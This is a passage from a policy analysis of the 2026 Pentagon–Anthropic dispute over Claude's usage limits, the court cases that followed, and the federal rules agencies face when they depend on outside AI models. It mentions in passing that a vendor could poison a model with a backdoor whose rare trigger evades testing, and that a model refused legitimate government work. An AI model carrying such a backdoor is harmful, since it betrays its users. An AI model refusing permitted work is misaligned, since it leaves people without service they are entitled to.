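Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version called Claude Gov. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

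In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth's AI strategy directed the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. The strategy also called for new models within 30 days of release.

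Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the limits. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

Trump announced the ban at 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

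On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under both laws. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had written the four-page memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

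### Two courts, two answers

On 9 March, Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) to overturn the determination under section 4713. The same day, it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation in a federal trial court in California.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked all three on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had not met the requirements of section 3252. He wrote that milder measures were unavailable, but the record did not show that anyone had considered them, and the wrong under secretary had assessed the risk. The government conceded that no statute supported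 his order to contractors. Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 determination. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the determination 2–1, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

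On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that it would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of purchases covered by the section 4713 determination, including through its contractors. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider orders. It is less clear how the two decisions apply together. Simona Grossi, a law professor who supported Anthropic in the California case, told FedScoop (*Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026) that the government would have to explain how it could carry out the determination without violating Lin's injunction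 against the order behind it.

### Whether a vendor's limits endanger operations

The Pentagon's basic argument is that commanders cannot depend on a tool whose maker reserves the right to decide what it is used for. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". In his memo, Michael goes further and warns of deliberate interference.

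Michael first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The evidence is against this, since Anthropic cannot access the model after handing it over and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The government offered nothing to rebut this, and its lawyers later wrote that such access was not the department's "true concern".

The government then raised a second concern, that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude before delivering it. This is technically possible. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before use, but tests can easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. However, the same concern applies to every developer of a closed model. The government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the case for singling out Anthropic depends on whether the company is less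 trustworthy than its competitors.

On trust, Michael cited Anthropic's hostility in the press and a report that one of its executives had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A supplier that openly insists on a limit gives its customer reason to expect a refusal, but that is different from secret sabotage, and the record contains no sign that Anthropic planned any. Officials also weakened the government's case by considering whether to compel Anthropic to supply Claude only days before they called the company a danger. A government could want a very capable model and still distrust its maker, but at the meeting on 24 February Hegseth said nothing about Claude being unsafe, according to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute.

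The Pentagon would have a stronger case if it dropped the talk of sabotage. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack may not have time to call. The refusals at the CDC also show that a model can turn down legitimate government work without any bad intent. A military buyer could reasonably want a supplier with no such limits.

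That is a good reason to buy another model, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. But to justify an exclusion, the Pentagon also had to show that declining to buy Claude would not be enough. It argued in court that ordinary purchasing powers would not cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor. This is a fair point in principle, because a contractor can build a model into its product without the buyer knowing. However, Michael didn't mention it in his memo, and Lin noted that existing rules restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

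### Whether a contract dispute counts as sabotage

Anthropic and its supporters argue that Congress wrote these laws for spies and saboteurs. Their reading is persuasive for section 3252, because a company that argues about its contract in public doesn't resemble the threats described in the law and the documents around it. The law refers to an "adversary", and the Senate report behind it described the risk of counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's own instructions from 2012 described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

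Section 4713 is harder for Anthropic. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", which suggests that it meant to cover suppliers who are not enemies. "Manipulate" is also broader than "subvert" and can describe conduct without malice. A developer who trains a model to refuse certain tasks has arguably manipulated its design to deny a use. Anthropic can answer that "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and that judges often read the last item in such a list as similar to the others. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower purpose.

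Under the broad reading, restricting a use is enough, so an agency head could start exclusion proceedings against almost any AI company. Nearly all of them have usage policies, and OpenAI's models on GenAI.mil have safeguards too. Anthropic warns in its petition of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. The agency would still have to show that an exclusion was necessary and that nothing milder would work. How much this protects a supplier depends on how closely judges check those findings.

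The two sides also disagree about the urgent procedure, which let Hegseth act before Anthropic could respond. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which suggests it had time to wait 30 days for a reply. But this doesn't prove that the urgency was false. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's announcement, and removing a model from working military systems overnight could have been more dangerous than phasing it out.

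### What the ban did to agencies

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump's order quickly. GSA suspended every Anthropic model on USAi the same day, so one office's decision cut off all the agencies that used Claude through the platform. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and Homeland Security's leaders called for firewall blocks. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The Treasury had removed the models from its systems by the end of the following week. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used the models.

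Some agencies apparently had to find out which of their systems relied on Claude. On 2 March, three days after the ban, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An up-to-date list of those systems would have made this easier.

The ban also affected companies that did no military work with Anthropic. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Over a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the orders. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced terminated contracts and might have to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

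Lin's March injunction ended the immediate pressure after four weeks, and some agencies went back to buying Claude. FedScoop found that the Federal Communications Commission had ordered it in May and July, and the Energy Department's top IT official said that "everybody wants" it. In early September the commerce secretary said Anthropic and the government were "in tune together", but Michael posted the next day that the company was still designated a supply chain risk at the Pentagon.

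No agency appears to have published what it cost to replace Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent, but that estimate does not cover the government's costs. The time limits are a better guide to the work involved. An agency can block a chatbot in an afternoon, but the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. That was a deadline set by its chief information officer, not a measurement of how long removal took, and nobody has shown that every replacement worked as well as the original.

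The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, after Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5. Analysts who used Mythos to find software flaws may have had no equal substitute. The headline links the loss to the supply chain dispute, but the Commerce Department had also intervened by then.

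### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the goods and technologies a company may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). They were presumably Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, since Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days before the withdrawal.

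A rule that bars foreign nationals from using a model can also cut off Americans, because a company that serves customers over the internet may be unable to tell which of them are foreign nationals. The safest way to comply is then to stop serving everyone. This may be why Anthropic withdrew the models, but it would not explain a loss of access at the NSA, where users are easy to identify.

An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary system for giving the government early access to top models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, and notes that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

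Unlike the February ban, the withdrawal involved no accusation that agencies had bought from the wrong company, and vetting Anthropic thoroughly would not have protected them. Using an older model would have, because the order covered only the two newest. Adopting models as fast as Hegseth wants increases this risk. A model released last week is more likely to attract a sudden government order than one that has been in use for a year, and the agency has had less time to find a substitute.

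### Why it is hard to leave a supplier

An agency that loses access to a model can usually sign up for another within days, but getting the same work out of the new one takes longer.

The standing instructions are the first thing to review when a model is replaced. A contractor might have spent months adjusting the claims assistant's instructions to correct errors specific to one model until its summaries were right. An instruction that kept the old model's summaries from running too long may cause the new one to leave out symptoms.

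Fine-tuning is harder to move. If the supplier fine-tuned a closed model for the agency, the adjusted weights stay on the supplier's computers. If the agency kept its training examples, it can take them to another supplier, but it has to pay for the training again and test the result.

Test sets work well for a replacement model if the agency owns them and experienced officers decided the right answers. They are less useful if the contractor holds the only copy. A test set can also unintentionally favour the old model, for example if officers started with that model's summaries and corrected only the obvious errors.

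Staff habits are easy to overlook when an agency replaces a model. After a year, claims officers know that the assistant is weak on handwritten forms and strong on hospital letters, and they check its work accordingly. A new model has different weaknesses, so officers may trust it on the wrong documents for a while, even if it is more accurate overall.

Discounted prices can also tie an agency to a supplier. Agencies now get 40 per cent off usage charges for Claude. If the benefits agency pays $300,000 a year at that rate and the discount ends, its bill rises to $500,000. A competitor might offer the same service for $300,000, but if moving costs $600,000 in contractor fees and staff time, the agency would need three years to recover that money and might reasonably stay and pay more. A supplier that can estimate the cost of moving can judge roughly how far to raise its price.

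### Preparing the claims assistant for a switch

Four remedies would make it easier for the benefits agency to replace its model, but they work differently depending on why the agency lost access. The entries in the table are inferences from who would control each part.

| Remedy | The supplier retires the model | The supplier refuses the use | The government bans the supplier | Another agency blocks the product |
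|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exportable data | Speeds up the move | Speeds up the move | Speeds up the move | Speeds up the move |
| A gateway with a second developer's model | Keeps the service running | Works if the second developer allows the use | Works if the ban does not cover the second developer | Works if the order does not cover both models |
| An open-weight reserve | Keeps the service running | Works if the model's licence allows the use | Fails if the ban covers the reserve's developer | Probably works, because the agency has its own copy |
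| Rehearsed switching | Shows how long the move takes | Shows whether the substitute accepts the work | Shows which systems use the supplier | Shows whether staff can switch without notice |

The cheapest remedy is for the agency to keep its own current copies of the instructions, training examples, test claims and logs, in formats that other software can read. It should collect them regularly, because a contractor in the middle of a dispute or a ban may be slow to help. Its right to them depends on the portability clauses in its contract. The copies won't keep the assistant running, but every other remedy takes longer without them.

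USAi gives agencies access to several companies' models through one gateway. When GSA removed Claude, agencies could presumably still use the platform's other models, but the single gateway also let GSA end every agency's access to Claude there at once. A gateway doesn't adapt instructions to a different model, so the contractor should write and test a separate set for the second model. It is also one more piece of software that an intruder can exploit, as the LiteLLM attack showed.

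An agency gets the most independence by keeping an open-weight model in reserve on its own machines. A less capable model might be good enough for the claims assistant, but an intelligence office that depends on Mythos probably could not replace it this way. The agency also has to consider who made the reserve model. An agency that had stored a DeepSeek model as its backup would have had to delete it in July 2026 or request an exception.

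The security approval could delay all of this, because outside an emergency the contractor would probably have to give 30 business days' notice before sending claims to a different AI company. The contractor can avoid the wait by including the second model in the authorization boundary from the start and having the agency accept it in advance.

The agency can only find out whether the arrangement works by practising the switch. Every three months, the contractor could run the agency's 1,060 test claims through the reserve model, then have officers use it for a day's real work. The agency should measure how long the switch takes and how many claims the reserve model gets wrong. It should also have the contractor cut off the main model completely during the exercise, because another tool may depend on it. For instance, the subcontractor that scans the forms might be using the same developer's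 model to read handwriting.

A rough calculation shows how much this preparation is worth. The agency handles 400 claims a working day. If the assistant saves 30 minutes on each and an officer's time costs $60 an hour, losing it would cost 200 hours, or $12,000, a day. A repeat of the June withdrawal would last about 12 working days and cost $144,000. If the agency lost the model for good and took as long to replace it as the Pentagon allowed itself, about 120 working days, the cost would be $1.44 million. With a rehearsed reserve that was ready in a day and equally fast to work with, the cost in either case would be $12,000.

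If the chance of such a permanent loss is 5 per cent a year, the reserve saves an average of about $71,000 a year in staff time (0.05 × $1,428,000). The agency could justify spending up to that amount on the reserve, and more if it counts the harm to disabled applicants who would wait longer for a decision. A second hosted model billed only for use would probably cost much less. A spare server with specialists on call could easily cost more, so the agency might share one with other agencies, but this arrangement would fail after a government-wide ban because they would all need the server on the same day.

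## What federal risk frameworks require for outside AI

No federal rule specifically requires the benefits agency to keep a reserve model. Several documents do set out what an agency should check when it relies on another company's AI. OMB's memoranda bind agencies, while most of NIST's AI documents are advice. None of these documents binds a supplier directly, so the supplier has to do only what the law and its contract require.

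Some of the newest documents have odd titles because President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists outcomes that any organisation can aim for, and three groups of them concern outside suppliers. Under GOVERN 6, an organisation has policies for risks from third-party software and data, and a plan for when a high-risk outside system fails. Under MAP 4, it identifies the risks of every component, including those made by other companies, and documents its safeguards for them. Under MANAGE 3, it keeps monitoring outside resources, including pre-trained models it builds on.

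In July 2024 NIST added a profile that applies its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. The profile suggests testing fallback arrangements, which can include doing the work by hand, and checking contracts for terms that would let a vendor end a critical service arbitrarily. An agency that had followed this advice would have been better prepared to lose Claude in February 2026, even though the government, not the vendor, ended the service.

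There is no certificate for following the framework and no required form of evidence. NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of its playbook's suggestions as suit them. This lets a hospital and a tax office use the same document, but it also lets two agencies both say they follow the framework when one tests its outside models monthly and the other has only written a policy.

### Supply chain controls and unfinished drafts

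NIST's guide to supply chain risk, SP 800-161, covers technology in general. OMB's standing policy on information systems directs agencies to write supply chain plans modeled on the guide. The guide's controls, listed in an appendix, build on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security safeguards.

Agencies must apply a baseline set of controls from that catalogue, and the system's sensitivity determines which baseline applies. The baselines include a contingency plan and agreements that require suppliers to report a compromise. For moderately and highly sensitive systems, they also require the developer to make only approved changes to items under change control. This could stop a silent change to the claims assistant's model, but only if somebody has listed the model as one of those items. Assessors accept documents, interviews and tests as evidence.

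Recording provenance and using a diverse set of suppliers would both help with outside AI. NIST left these controls out of all three of its baselines, so an agency applies them only if it chooses to.

NIST is writing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. It hoped to publish the first draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated after that fiscal year ended, the project had produced a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. An overlay for assistants based on language models was still a proposal, so no overlay fits the claims assistant.

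The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It recommends giving the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware, and using an AI bill of materials. It also says that an organisation should ensure, before signing with a supplier, that the supplier's training methods and input data are "accessible and transparent". Few agencies could do that, because the big developers disclose so little. For other matters, such as the security terms of supplier contracts, the draft mostly says that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

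The profile is voluntary and would remain so once final. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST was still reviewing them in the autumn, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*. A separate draft from NIST (2026), open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them. It will give agencies and vendors shared terms but no new duties.

It is also unsettled who should do what when an outside model causes harm. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. The workshop's report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), leaves the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users to future work.

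### OMB's rules for high-impact AI

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, has more force. It covers all executive agencies, including the Pentagon's ordinary office systems, and its strictest rules apply to high-impact AI. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for deciding who gets a benefit, so the claims assistant would normally qualify. This is true even though an officer makes the final decision, because the category applies with or without human oversight. An official who thinks the assistant is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

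For high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test the system before launch in a way that reflects real work;
- complete an impact assessment, have someone at the agency who did not help develop the system review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk;
- monitor the system for harm and for changes after launch;
- train the staff who use it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe;
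- give people affected by a decision timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. If a system does not meet them, the agency must safely stop using it.

OMB anticipated that many agencies would not have the model itself. An agency without access to the code, model or data must test in other ways, such as sending questions to the service and studying its answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting results back. Such tests can easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, even when the agency fully complies with the testing rule.

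The impact assessment is harder to complete for an outside model. In it, an agency must summarize the data used to train and test the AI and judge whether that data suits the purpose. The benefits agency can get information about the data only from the developer, through the contractor. OMB does not say how detailed the summary must be, so a paragraph copied from a model card might satisfy a lenient reviewer.

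The monitoring duty is the most useful one for catching changes that a supplier does not announce. OMB requires agencies to have monitoring that can detect changes to a system after deployment, and to plan to reassess the system after a significant modification. An agency would meet the monitoring duty better by regularly running the 1,060 test claims than by relying on the supplier to announce changes.

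Chief AI officers can waive a practice for a particular system if they find in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". They cannot delegate this decision, and they must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Small pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable.

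The second ground for a waiver could make waivers easier to get for agencies that already depend on a system. Suppose the contractor refuses to supply the training-data summary. An agency that has barely started using the assistant can stop, but one whose officers have used it for three years and would face a backlog without it has a much stronger case for a waiver. FedRAMP had the same difficulty with Microsoft's GCC High.

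### OMB's rules for buying AI

The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, which Vought signed on the same day in April 2025, governs what goes into contracts. It applies to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts once an agency renews or extends them. Some of its provisions are worded much more strongly than others.

| Subject | Strength of the wording | What it means for the claims assistant |
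|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | Must | The contract has to let the agency evaluate the assistant regularly, and the vendor has to give it the access and time |
| Lock-in | Must | The contract needs terms that keep the cost of switching down, such as portable data and models, knowledge transfer and clear pricing |
| New versions | Encouraged | The agency can require a new version to meet a standard first, or require a return to the old one if it fails |
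| New AI features | Should consider | The agency can require notice before the vendor adds them |
| American AI | Policy, consistent with law | The agency should favour products developed and produced in the United States |

The wording is weakest for the changes that agencies have the most trouble seeing. The sentence on new features begins "As required by Section 3(g)", but that section sets up a website for sharing best practices and contains no such requirement. An agency could sign a contract that doesn't require the vendor to announce new features and still comply.

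The right to test partly makes up for this. Vought gives quarterly or twice-yearly testing as examples. Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 lasted about 30 days before the main fix, so one test on a random day each quarter would have had about a one in three chance of falling within it. For OpenAI's sycophantic update, which lasted about four days, the chance would have been about 4 per cent. Even a test run during the fault would have revealed it only if it affected enough of the test claims for anyone to notice. Quarterly testing is reasonable for detecting slow decline but much too infrequent for catching short faults.

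The two memoranda also give conflicting advice about test data. M-25-21 lets an agency give its evaluation data to the vendor, while M-25-22 says the vendor should not have access to data used for independent evaluations. M-25-22's approach is safer, because a contractor that knows the test claims could adjust its instructions until the assistant passes. But it is difficult to follow with a hosted service, since every test claim passes through the contractor's platform and may stay in its logs. The agency could keep some claims in reserve and replace part of the test set before each test.

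To limit lock-in, Vought says agencies can count certain pricing practices in a bid's favor, including having no minimum spending, exclusive discounts or tied products. Anthropic's government offer has no minimum purchase, which fits that advice, but its large discount could still tie an agency to the product.

The memorandum gives no test for which models qualify for its preference for American AI. Vought does not say whether a model counts as American if a firm in Virginia fine-tuned it but Alibaba trained the base model. A contracting officer could reasonably accept the vendor's label. An officer who wanted to know more would have to ask about the base model, which the memorandum does not require.

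M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with AI inside, but it would probably cover a word processor that people use mainly for its AI. A product's status could therefore change as the vendor adds features and staff habits change, without a new purchase to prompt a review. The memo also exempts AI that a contractor uses at its own option, though agencies must decide whether any circumstances call for disclosure. If the claims contract requires readable text from scanned forms but does not mention AI, the subcontractor's scanning tool might count as optional use.

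Both memoranda exclude national security systems, so neither governs an AI system like Maven that helps officers choose targets. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 covers AI at national security agencies. It calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and for protecting advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Although there are good reasons to keep the details of military testing secret, excluding national security systems means that the public rules are strictest for benefit decisions, which people can appeal, and do not cover decisions about whom to attack.

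### Defence law and software attestations

Congress set some requirements for the Pentagon in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to write a policy on AI security, covering threats such as model tampering, malicious model files, hidden instructions and attacks through suppliers. Section 1513 directed it to develop security requirements for companies that build or host AI for the department, and to add them to its purchasing rules. Those requirements must cover poisoned data, among other risks. Section 1532 required the department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, about seven months before Homeland Security's order to civilian agencies.

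Section 1513 is potentially the strongest measure for outside AI because it is meant to apply to the suppliers themselves, though only once the department has written the requirements into its contracts. It would not help the benefits agency directly, but a developer that improves its security for the Pentagon may well improve it for all its customers.

OMB has moved towards fewer fixed requirements for civilian software. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that before using certain third-party software, agencies used to need a signed common form from the producer attesting that it followed secure development practices. OMB ended that requirement on 23 January in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calling the old process "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep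 a complete inventory of software and hardware and have a policy for checking it, but they can decide whether to use the form or require a software bill of materials.

OMB's criticism of the form had merit, because the form recorded what a producer said about itself and could not show whether a model had a backdoor. But it gave every agency the same minimum, including small agencies with nobody to design a replacement. It also put the producer's statement on record, which could matter if it proved false.

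The optional bill of materials would be worth having for the claims assistant. For cloud platforms, OMB advises agencies to require a list of what is running in production. Such a list would have shown whether the contractor had installed one of the malicious LiteLLM releases in March 2026. It would not normally include the model's training data.

### The allied guidance

Australia wrote the fullest guide to AI supply chains, and agencies from seven other countries endorsed it, including the US National Security Agency. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* divides the supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It gives buyers questions to put to a vendor, such as:

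- where the training data comes from, and how the vendor checks it for tampering;
- how the vendor verifies that a saved model is not compromised;
- how it keeps software libraries from adding vulnerabilities;
- how it limits the ways into its infrastructure and hardware;
- how it protects itself from other companies' poor security.

The guidance also recommends contract terms on audit rights, continuity of service and the use of customers' data for training. It advises customers to keep a register of approved model versions and test each new one before using it. These recommendations are only advisory, and buyers can rely on a vendor's answers only as far as they can check them.

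The guidance cites joint reporting that adversaries are "already poisoning AI training data". This seems to contradict the American intelligence researchers who found no hidden triggers in the wild, but both statements could be true, because poisoning also includes crude attempts to make a model less accurate or more biased, which need no trigger. The guidance gives agencies a reason to check their data, but it names no poisoned government model and does not show how often such attacks succeed.

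### The claims assistant under each framework

The table applies the documents to five failures of the claims assistant. "Binding" means the agency has a duty, not that the supplier does. The entries are judgments about how general wording would apply to this case. The table leaves out FedRAMP, OMB's rules on truthful and neutral models, and GSA's AI clause. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the clause would take effect on 19 October.

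| Framework | Poisoned data | Silent change | Platform breach | Shared outage | Lost access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI framework, generative AI profile and draft cyber profile | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory |
| SP 800-161 and the baseline controls | Advisory | Binding if the model is under change control | Binding | Binding (contingency plan) | Advisory |
| M-25-21 | Binding (data summary) | Binding (monitoring) | Absent | Binding where practicable (fail-safe) | Absent |
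| M-25-22 | Advisory | Binding on the right to test; advisory on notice | Binding (authorization to operate) | Absent | Binding (portability) |
| Defence authorization act | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| OMB's 2026 software policy | Absent | Absent | Binding (assurance policy); advisory on component lists | Absent | Absent |
| Allied guidance | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory |

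The row for the defence act is empty because the agency is civilian. A Pentagon office would have some binding entries in that row, but M-25-21 and M-25-22 would not be binding for its assistant if the assistant were part of a national security system.

A binding requirement can be easy to meet. For poisoned data, the agency needs a summary of the training data, but neither it nor the vendor has to show that the data is clean. For lost access, portable data makes it easier to switch models but doesn't keep the assistant running in the meantime.

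The gap is widest for shared outages. Both binding entries concern the agency's own system, and neither requires it to find out who else depends on the same supplier. An agency could meet them with a backup model in the same data centre as the main one, and ten agencies could each have an approved contingency plan that relies on the same second company. Only a body that sees all the plans could notice this. OMB is the obvious candidate to review them because it already collects the AI inventories.

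### How far agencies comply

Public evidence on compliance is thin and much of it is indirect. Agencies labelled about 12 per cent of their 2025 AI use cases high-impact, and Veterans Affairs reported nearly half of those. Veterans Affairs may make more high-impact decisions than other departments, or it may apply the definition more strictly.

The definition of high-impact AI is open to interpretation. In August 2026 the government's personnel office said that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's own list presumes that AI used for hiring and pre-employment screening is. The two positions are compatible because the presumption applies only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, and the output of a tool that merely supports an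 evaluator may not be. But most agencies could describe their AI as merely supporting someone, as the benefits agency could with the claims assistant.

OMB's two memoranda define high-impact AI differently. M-25-21 covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision, while a footnote in M-25-22 says "the primary basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so the M-25-22 wording would cover fewer systems.

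Agencies could settle many of these arguments by measuring how often officers follow wrong suggestions. For example, the benefits agency could give officers 100 claims with deliberately wrong suggestions. The assistant has limited influence if officers correct 90 of them, but it is a principal basis for the decision if they approve 80 as suggested, even if the agency has classified it differently.

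Audits give some reason to doubt that agencies will meet these requirements. In December 2020 GAO reported that none of 23 civilian agencies had fully adopted all seven basic practices for managing supply chain risks in information technology, and 14 had adopted none. Agencies have had time to improve since then, but those practices were simpler than any involving a model's training data. In January 2026 the inspector general for Veterans Affairs, the department that reports the most high-impact AI, warned that its health service had no formal process for tracking risks from the AI chat tools its clinicians used.

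Human oversight is probably another weak point, judging by the Agriculture Department official whom Will quoted. An agency that no longer employs enough reviewers would struggle to meet OMB's oversight requirement.

No government-wide count of waivers appears to be public, but one could be compiled from agency websites, since each agency must publish its waivers or state that it has none. OMB also requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually, which would give an auditor a list to sample from. For each system sampled, the auditor could request the impact assessment, the latest test results and any waiver. The training-data summary for a system built on an outside model would be the most informative document, because it would show what vendors actually provide.

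### Whether buying power can get the missing information

These frameworks arguably assume access that most buyers lack. The allied guidance, for example, lists 11 ways to reduce risks in models, but a customer using a closed model on a contractor's platform can fully carry out about four: choose a reputable supplier, test performance, compare the answers with another model's, and monitor inputs and outputs. Most of the others, such as using safe file formats and pruning the model's weights, require the model's files or the developer's help.

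A counterargument is that the federal government is a very large customer and can demand this access before it pays. Some evidence supports this. GSA has won large discounts, as well as limits on vendors' access to USAi chats. The Pentagon persuaded Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions on use, and IBM's openness shows that fuller disclosure is possible.

But the government has had less success learning how products work internally, as FedRAMP found when it asked Microsoft for encryption diagrams. Robles reported that the final version of GSA's AI clause includes changes that industry groups had requested. A supplier has more reason to refuse to list its training sources than to refuse a discount, because a discount reduces revenue from one customer, while the list could help competitors or people who want to sue over copyright.

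A single agency has far less bargaining power than the government as a whole. The benefits agency spends $300,000 a year on model use, about 0.002 per cent of what Anthropic pays annually to rent one data centre. The agency is also not the developer's direct customer. It would need GSA or OMB to make the demand on behalf of many agencies.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and vendors struggle to work out when in a purchase to do the risk and impact assessments. M-25-21 requires the impact assessment before deployment, which can be months after the agency has signed the contract. By then the contractor has less reason to answer awkward questions, because it already has the business. An agency that drafts the assessment before choosing a vendor can make supplying any missing information a condition of the award.

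Even under contract, a supplier can't disclose what it doesn't know, such as who wrote much of its training text or whether some of that text is poisoned.

Buying power is most promising as a way to get facts that a supplier already has and can easily share, such as which model version is running, when it last changed, which data centre it uses and which other companies handle the data. These facts would help with unannounced changes and shared outages, where the binding rules are weak, and they reveal few trade secrets. GSA could test its influence by asking every AI vendor for the same short list of facts and recording which vendors refuse.

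## Contract terms that pass duties down the supply chain

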